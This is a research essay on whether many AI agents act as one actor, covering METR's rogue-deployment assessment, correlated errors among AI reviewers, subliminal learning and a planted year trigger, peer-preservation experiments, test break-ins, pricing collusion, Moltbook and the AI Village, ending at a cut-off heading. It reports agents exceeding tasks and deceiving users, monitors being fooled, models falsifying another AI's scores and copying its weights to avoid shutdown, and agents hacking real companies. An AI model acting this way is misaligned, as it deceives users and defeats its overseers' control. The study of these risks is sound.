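OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step can look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

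One of the minor incidents counts against the idea that a developer's internal AI agents all share the same access. The model explored its user's other machines without a good reason, then tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. In that case, at least, the agent had only the access its user had.

The AI in the GitHub incident doesn't seem to have been gathering power for itself or its company, either. OpenAI's model broke the rules to finish its task, and in doing so gave some of OpenAI's research to a competitor's model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating.

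### Could agents run a deployment of their own?

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and whether they could keep it going. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

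METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or protected one against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

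METR tested the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, all of which they would need for a hidden deployment.

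METR assessed motive mostly from what agents had already done. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

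The "motive" here is to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it, rather than to take over. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached for this purpose. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that wants more computing power for its own task has a reason to start a small rogue deployment, but no obvious reason to join thousands of others in a common plan.

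METR also tested Anthropic's safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company pretending to be an evil Claude, and he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives monitors the equivalent of those notes, so METR thought these models would find it very hard to do what its researcher did. This conclusion holds only as long as models need to reason in words and their words reflect what they are doing.

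The list of incidents shows what agents can do, but it is poor evidence of how often they do it. METR picked 18 of the cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests because they were the most interesting. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic, probably because it publishes more about its models' failures. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the severity of all the incidents, including seven of its own. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

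The overall verdict covers models from early 2026, and developers have built stronger ones since. It also covers only agents that act without permission. A monitor that catches disobedient agents is little help if the agents are obeying an executive who is planning a coup, particularly if the executive controls the monitor.

The evidence for the second route is much thinner. Stix and colleagues note the nearest public example of a hidden loyalty, a minor one: xAI's Grok 3 at one point had a system prompt that included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That instruction became public in a widely used product, and a similar one in a model used by five people might never come out.

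| Route | Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Many instances work on the next model | Observed at Anthropic |
| | Agents break rules and deceive users | Observed, mostly to complete their own tasks |
| | Instances share a long-term aim of their own | METR knew of no bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| | Agents run without permission | Plausible on a small scale, in METR's judgement |
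| | They survive a determined attempt to stop them | Beyond the agents of early 2026, in METR's judgement |
| | They pass their aim on to their successors | Untested |
| Loyal AI | A few people control a much stronger model | Developers restrict some internal models, but no known group has used one this way |
| | The AI replaces the people a coup would need | Partly true of AI research, untested for armies and governments |
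| | The group takes power before anyone can stop it | Untested |

### Thirty thousand agents, but how many actors?

An instance fixing a bug at Anthropic has its own task and context, and usually doesn't need to know what the other 29,999 are doing, which is a good reason to doubt that the workforce acts as a single actor today. The separation isn't complete, because instances working on the same code can read what others have left there. Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The July 2026 attack on the startup Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing is more direct evidence on whether agents can coordinate. Copies that share a flaw might also do the same harmful thing without communicating.

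Human direction protects better against the first route than against the second. People still set Claude's tasks at Anthropic, but a person who gives an agent a goal and later checks the result may know little about the many small decisions in between. On the second route, the plotters use human direction to control the workforce. Having many people assign the work protects against this, as long as none of them can redirect all of it alone.

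Companies also use several models at once, which makes it less likely that the whole workforce shares one hidden aim. An older model that the company trusts can monitor a newer one. However, Stix and colleagues point out that employees may retrain a model for their own purposes, and that these versions are hard to track. Another employee could then reuse a flawed version without knowing it.

The remaining protection is that rivals have similar workforces, which could help stop one company's agents if they went wrong. But each extra workforce could also go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four companies has an independent 5 percent chance per year of a dangerous failure. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is then about 18.5 percent. The rivals would have to stop about three-quarters of the failures for four workforces to be as safe as a single workforce with no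 rivals.

To do that, they have to notice in time. Rivals mostly see only what a company releases, and governments may not see much more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, because most obligations begin when a company releases a system. But Stix and colleagues reviewed over twenty passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. If courts accepted that reading, regulators could demand information about internal workforces under some existing laws.

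## Do copies of one model, and models of different developers, fail together?

The chance that at least one of four companies' AI workforces fails in a year is 18.5 percent if they fail independently. If they all had the same flaw, that chance could fall to 5 percent, because they would fail together. But then the rivals that were supposed to stop a company's agents would be failing too.

The unity assumption covers three claims about copies:

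- They share dispositions, so in the same situation they tend to make the same choice.
- They fail in the same cases, so what one gets wrong, the others get wrong too.
- They pursue a joint plan and put a common aim ahead of their separate tasks.

Repeated tests in the same situation can show shared dispositions. Showing shared failures requires a record of the cases each system got wrong and an estimate of how much overlap chance alone would produce. Systems with the same flaw can fail in the same cases without coordinating, as identical smoke alarms with the same faulty sensor would. Showing a joint plan therefore requires much stronger evidence, such as agents giving up their own tasks for a shared aim.

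Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs acting on a joint plan. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for having many AIs assumes that the AIs' flaws are independent, so shared failures across developers would be enough to damage it, even without such a plan.

### How many copies run at once?

OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, handled about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026, half the volume that Cloutier and colleagues report for Fireworks. If one instance writes 50 tokens a second without stopping, it produces 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 million tokens a day, so

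20 trillion / 4.32 million ≈ 4.6 million streams of text at once

This estimate is too high if the 20 trillion includes input, as figures for tokens processed normally do. A model processes input many tokens at a time, much faster than it generates output, and a coding agent may reprocess a long history before each short action. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input (a guess, since Cloutier and colleagues don't give the split), about 460,000 streams would be enough.

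The estimate also omits ChatGPT, OpenAI's internal use, and instances that write nothing while they wait for a program to finish, all of which make it too low. A reasonable range for the API is a few hundred thousand to a few million instances, spread over several models. That is far more than the 30,000 research agents at Anthropic and far fewer than the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's argument.

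Copies with the same flaw don't necessarily fail at the same moment. If a flaw appeared in one task in 100,000, and 460,000 instances were each doing an unrelated task, about five would be failing, probably for different customers. All of them would fail together only if something triggered the flaw everywhere at once, such as a date or an update to widely used software. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such a trigger into models, which appeared well behaved but wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

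### Five reviewers with the same blind spot

Developers increasingly use AI to check AI's work, so shared failures matter even if they are rare. Suppose five AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

Some faults are harder to spot than others. The beta-binomial model gives each fault its own probability of being missed, which is the same for every reviewer. These probabilities vary between faults according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average miss rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 1 / (a + b + 1). For a miss rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, a must be 0.1 and b must be 0.9. With these values, most faults are either obvious to all reviewers or nearly invisible to all of them.

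If k reviewers have already missed a fault, the next one misses it with probability

(a + k) / (a + b + k)

This gives 10 percent for the first reviewer, 55 for the second, and then 70, 77.5 and 82. The probability that all five miss the fault is

0.10 × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.775 × 0.82 ≈ 0.024

All five reviewers miss a fault 2.4 percent of the time, over two thousand times the rate for independent reviewers. If a single alarm is enough to stop the work, five reviewers still miss only a quarter as many faults as one. If the company goes by majority vote, a fault gets through whenever at least three reviewers miss it. That happens 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.86 percent for independent reviewers, so the vote is barely better than one reviewer.

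The correlation alone doesn't determine these results. Suppose all five reviewers give the same verdict on half the faults and judge the other half independently. The correlation is again 0.5, but 5 percent of faults now get past all five.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models from one leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the analysis controlled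 for company and, where it was known, architecture.

Random choice is a low bar, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with a different problem, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

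Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, but they tested only multiple-choice questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula turns the correlation ρ into a number of independent judges:

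effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, the result is 1.4. Frontier judges from different companies didn't seem to be less correlated than judges from the same company. Their average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

The 0.56 may be too high, because wrong labels in the test data would look like shared errors. A judge with 92 percent accuracy gets about 32 of the 400 pairs wrong. If eight of the labels are wrong, three good judges will all appear to make the same eight mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately flipping some labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker judges. But those judges make many more real errors, which would hide the effect of the wrong labels.

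In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong less than once. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, often on questions that divided them. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective judges, so people share errors too, but less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

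The table puts the measured correlations into the beta-binomial model, keeping five reviewers and a 10 percent miss rate.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | All five miss | At least three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent reviewers | 0.001% | 0.86% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built on small open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.34% | 5.0% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families, Kohli | 1.4% | 7.4% |
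| 0.50 | Assumed above | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok, Hossain and colleagues | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| 1 | Reviewers that always agree | 10% | 10% |

The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) fit this pattern. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but a majority vote can't be used to identify which one.

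Weaker models can add some independence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90 to 91.5 percent because the weaker judges make more mistakes. This gives some support to using an older, trusted model to monitor a newer one, as long as the older model can understand what it is monitoring.

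Shared judgement can also do harm when nothing has obviously failed. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random.

The best-known claim of similarity is weaker evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for 50 answers each to open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time. Answers from different models averaged 71 to 82 percent on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same request score as similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs whose ideas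 differed passed the original study's 0.8 threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When the later study tested 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers about time compared it to a river. However, time was among the least varied of its twelve topics, and neither study asked people the same questions.

### Do dispositions pass from one model to another?

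Copies of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same dispositions. Successors and other companies' models might also acquire these dispositions through training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency towards misalignment. The teacher then generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the trait. A "student" model trained on this data still acquires the trait, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers does not.

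Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect with animals and extended it to politicians. In one test, the control version of Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student of a teacher model that favored Trump named him in about 78 percent. Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect, and Qwen's preference for some animals fell.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training, and in 13 percent when the prompt was blank, not far above the original 9 percent. Identical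 copies can therefore behave quite differently if their users give them different prompts.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced subliminal learning by retraining all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. The effect can also cross between different models, though much more weakly. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97 percent of students beat every control, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among those that did. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19 percent beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points among those that did.

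This suggests that hidden traits pass more easily to a company's own later models than to its rivals', at least when the later model is built from the earlier one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a trait that reaches the first student in a chain fades only slowly in later ones. A misaligned AI could therefore pass a trait to its successors unnoticed, although nobody has shown this for a long-term aim. Rivals that distil a model are less exposed to transfer through numbers, but they collect ordinary text, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through such text.

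### Will models protect each other?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, comes closer to testing for a joint plan. It gave eight leading models tasks that would harm another AI, and told them only about their past interactions with it. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company instructs Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models falsified the other AI's test scores, or copied its weights to another server when they thought nobody was watching.

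According to Fortune, Google DeepMind had just traced earlier findings about AI self-preservation largely to the wording of the prompts. The new study avoids the most obvious version of this problem because none of its models had instructions to protect anyone. But a story about an AI whose colleague is about to be shut down may still cue models to protect the colleague, since their training data includes plenty of fiction about loyal machines.

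Even if we take the result at face value, a model that helps another in a staged scenario hasn't joined a common plan. The result is more worrying for AI review, because a reviewer could deliberately raise another model's scores to save it from shutdown. The five reviewers above missed faults by accident, and tests for that kind of error wouldn't reveal deliberate inflation. Goel and colleagues found a milder bias that doesn't depend on a shutdown threat. After controlling for accuracy, they found that AI judges still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

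### Were the 2026 break-ins the fault of the models or the tests?

Outside experiments, the nearest thing to a shared failure across developers is the series of break-ins during safety tests listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two.

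Four developers' models therefore did much the same thing within a few months. They probably didn't do it at the same time, since Google's cases dated from May and came out only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A break-in of this kind needs two things to go wrong:

chance of a break-in = chance that the test leaves a way out × chance that the model uses it

Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave Muse internet access during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. If several developers hire the same evaluator, one mistake in its set-up could lead to break-ins by otherwise unrelated models. But KTVU names Irregular only in Meta's case, so a shared evaluator can't yet explain the whole series of break-ins.

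The second factor depends partly on the instructions. Google's and Meta's cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where attacking something is usually the task. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise has made a bad mistake, but it hasn't disobeyed anyone. If all four models made that mistake, they share a tendency not to check whether a target is real.

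Anthropic's large review doesn't show how strong that disposition is, because most of its 141,000 runs may have had no way out. Three organisations in 141,000 runs is one per 47,000, but if only 300 runs had a way out, the rate among those would be one in 100.

Separating the two causes would require running several developers' models in the same set-up, and then each model in several set-ups. *The Troy Moment* (2026) does the first part on a small scale, using software-repair tasks in which agents could cross a protected boundary. Claude Fable argued that it was not authorised to cross the boundary just because another agent had. OpenAI's Sol largely ignored what other agents had done but could act on a forged sign of authority, and Gemini treated the matter as a security question. These differences are tentative, since the check on longer tasks had only 40 usable runs, four of them with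 Gemini, but they suggest that models can respond differently to the same situation.

One developer's agents may also have recognisable habits. After AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noted that their tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to OpenAI, though it wouldn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

The test set-up is the better-supported common cause so far, because any model needs a route to an outside company to attack it. Closing that route would prevent a repeat in testing but wouldn't change the models. Customers routinely give the same models internet access and real passwords, and a failure to check the target would matter much more there.

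## What do groups of interacting language-model agents do?

Models can make the same mistake without exchanging messages. When they interact, the group may also do things its members wouldn't do alone.

### How copies agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built groups of 24 agents that all ran the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees a record of its last five interactions but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

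Pairs rarely match at first, but agents almost always repeat their letter after a match and switch after a failure. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore becomes easier to match and spreads further. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents settled about as quickly.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M about half the time in its first two interactions (50.8 and 48.7 percent) and 56.3 percent of the time in its third.

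The bias comes from how the model responds to its history. A Llama agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8 percent of the time. Later interactions amplify the difference because M is now more likely to match a partner's choice. A test of first choices would miss the bias, but a tester could find it in a single agent by supplying the histories that interaction produces.

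Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always played the other one. In similar experiments, groups of people switch when about 25 percent of members are committed to the alternative. For the models, the threshold ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had to give up. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

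Copies can therefore end up acting alike without a joint plan, and a single agent that never changes its choice can sometimes change what all the others do. But agents in this game have no reason to prefer one letter to another, and an agent with a real task might be much harder to influence. Ashery and colleagues also tested only groups whose agents all ran the same model, so their thresholds may not apply to mixed groups.

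*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the game with newer open-weight models. At first every agent saw the names in the same order, and groups agreed mainly because their members already preferred the same name. When each agent saw the names in its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven models, and an eighth model no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters from the start, so their result does not depend on a shared order.

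### High prices without an agreement

Sellers in a market are supposed to compete, unlike agents in the naming game, which earn points for agreeing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents each run a firm and told them to maximise long-run profit over 300 periods. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody suggested that they cooperate, but each could see the other's past prices. With a production cost of 1, one-off competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92.

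GPT-4 agents charged about 1.69 when the prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more, and more than that when it stressed profit instead. Prices were still high with a newer model. When the researchers ran the profit-focused prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

The agents can compete on price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), they set prices within 5 percent of the competitive price when they played only once. Repetition changes the incentives. In the four-firm market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each firm earns 0.20 per period if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if all compete. A firm that undercuts the others earns 0.34 in that period, a gain of 0.14, but loses 0.12 in each period of competition that follows. Undercutting therefore leaves it worse off if the others retaliate for at least two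 periods. If every agent expects retaliation, prices can stay high without any agreement.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such expectations affect pricing. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

Lee's experiment is the best comparison of same-model and mixed groups. It used the cheapest current model from each of four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. In same-model markets, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

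Mixing the models didn't reliably restore competition. Across all mixtures, Lee found no significant difference from the same-model markets. Adding Gemini made markets more collusive, and adding Claude made them less so. Only the market with one agent from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. Gemini tended to hold the price up, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and took more of the profit. Customers paid more even though each agent was still competing for its own firm, so the kind of harm the competition assumption describes doesn't require the agents to be unified.

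Other differences between sellers matter more than who developed their models. Keppo and colleagues measured how far agents based on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices above the competitive level. A "patient" agent has a prompt that gives it a long time horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
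| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one older kind of learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An agent's behavior also depends on what it can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents with a full record of their rival's prices could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller took every customer. Agents that saw only summaries that hid the rival's prices priced much closer to the competitive level. Regulators who inspected only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

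### Why do the same agents ruin a commons?

Restraint helps sellers in a market at their customers' expense, but in a commons, such as a shared fishery, it helps everyone in the group. Agents are often bad at this second kind of restraint. *GovSim*, a 2024 simulation of fishing, grazing and pollution, is the standard early test. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, and most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of taking too much.

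Better reasoning doesn't reliably make language-model agents cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoners didn't consistently cooperate, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

One likely reason for the contrast with pricing is that agents can recover from a price war by raising prices again, whereas a depleted commons may never recover. In the version in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a single round in which everyone takes the selfish option can permanently empty a full stock, so the agents never get to learn from retaliation. Companies that let agents share a budget or limited computing power could have the same problem, though a hard limit on each agent's use would prevent most of it.

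### Are the agents just repeating what they have read?

These experiments have three weaknesses. The results may depend on the wording of the prompt, the models may be imitating published human experiments, and the tasks are far simpler than real work.

Prompt wording affects how agents behave, but usually less than in the most dramatic examples. In Bin Tareaf's tests, listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Across all models, though, presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information shifted it in 56 of 111. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study in which rewording changed the numerical results but left the group's overall behaviour similar. The two prompts used by Fish and colleagues had the same kind of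 effect.

The second objection is harder to dismiss. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that nobody could distinguish the naming-game results from a model repeating experiments in its training data. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that the aim was to study how groups of models behave in a well-established experiment, not whether conventions would emerge under any conditions. That partly concedes the objection, but the thresholds of 2 to 67 percent are a better answer, because models repeating the human result should have tipped at around 25 percent.

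Bin Tareaf tested directly for imitation by changing the payoffs of familiar games. In one, an agent received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it should have rejected anything lower. Only one of twelve models set its threshold at 40, two moved theirs partway towards it, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Most of these models were therefore not simply following the incentives. But all twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the one that got it right was the only one trained to reason, so larger reasoning models may well do better.

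Keppo and colleagues argue, in the context of antitrust law, that it makes little difference to the people who pay the higher price whether an agent worked out its strategy or copied it from an economics textbook. The distinction matters more for prediction, because an agent may drop a copied strategy in a situation the textbook doesn't cover.

As real-world evidence, Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that in local markets with two competitors, margins rose where both had adopted pricing software but not where only one had. That software wasn't based on language models. Keppo and colleagues say language-model pricing software has been deployed too recently for public data to exist on a useful scale.

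### How many agents were there on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and was a much less controlled test. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a home page on which Moltbook claimed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there were fewer posts than agents, well over a million of the accounts had probably never posted.

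Agents registered on Moltbook with an API key, and linking an account to a human operator was optional. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, but other studies give reasons to doubt this. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

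*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents running on their own from agents that people were prompting. Software on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person who keeps stepping in makes the intervals irregular. About 37 percent of accounts had an irregular pattern. The paper could check this method after a security breach on 31 January took the site offline and operators had to log their agents back in. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted were from the irregular group, as we would expect if people were watching those accounts closely.

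This is good evidence that people were involved, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular post. A person might prompt an agent at irregular times and let it choose the wording, or write detailed instructions for an agent that posts on a regular schedule. The 37 percent is therefore a rough measure of human involvement, and people may also have directed some of the rest.

The agents conversed much less than the totals suggest. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 93.8 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented on the first's posts in return. Attention was also very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of upvotes. One account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384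 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of their communities and enforced those norms on others. Agents can converge in this way without ever holding a conversation, for example by copying the style of popular posts. But if people steered many of the accounts, they may have done some of the enforcing themselves. The two million accounts represent far fewer than two million independent actors.

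### What happens when agents work together for months?

The AI Village is a smaller public experiment with clearer records. Its agents come from several developers, and each has its own computer, a memory file and access to a group chat. They share goals such as raising money for charity. The experiment has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account published in *Asterisk*.

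Individual agents have improved. The AI Village's own review of 2025 reports that o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated that it had a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither. Opus 4.5 finished 15 games in a chess tournament, compared with 8 for the older Sonnet 3.7.

However, groups with better members still failed. In one game, some agents were secret saboteurs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the public chat that it was one of them. Opus 4.5 noticed. Sonnet denied it, even after Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, and others began to doubt the evidence. The group abandoned its correct conclusion, and Opus 4.5 apologised for having spread "unverified information".

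Memory makes such errors last. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to save, and it later summarises its own notes. Agents tend to preserve their conclusions better than their doubts about them. When the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool the agents had built, they recorded the reply as support. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

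Human correction didn't always help. The agents voted one member out of the game after a technical fault. An administrator explained the next day that the fault had been real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one noted in its memory that the member had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A supervisor who corrects a group of agents may therefore also have to correct their records.

The Village has no control group of single agents with the same goals, so we can't measure how much of this comes from interaction. Its agents run on a mix of models, so it does show that groups can settle on a falsehood without sharing weights. Kozobarich also describes a controlled experiment in which agents heard others present persuasive false evidence in a discussion and later remembered the false claims as facts.

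Outsiders can exploit this kind of trust. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat, memory and control of a computer, and some tried to make the agents misbehave. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to each other. The study reports eleven selected cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common these failures are.

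Kozobarich recounts another episode from the study, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them and took their agreement as confirmation. But both had relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might already have controlled, so a third agent that checked it would have added no further evidence.

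## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about agents acting together?

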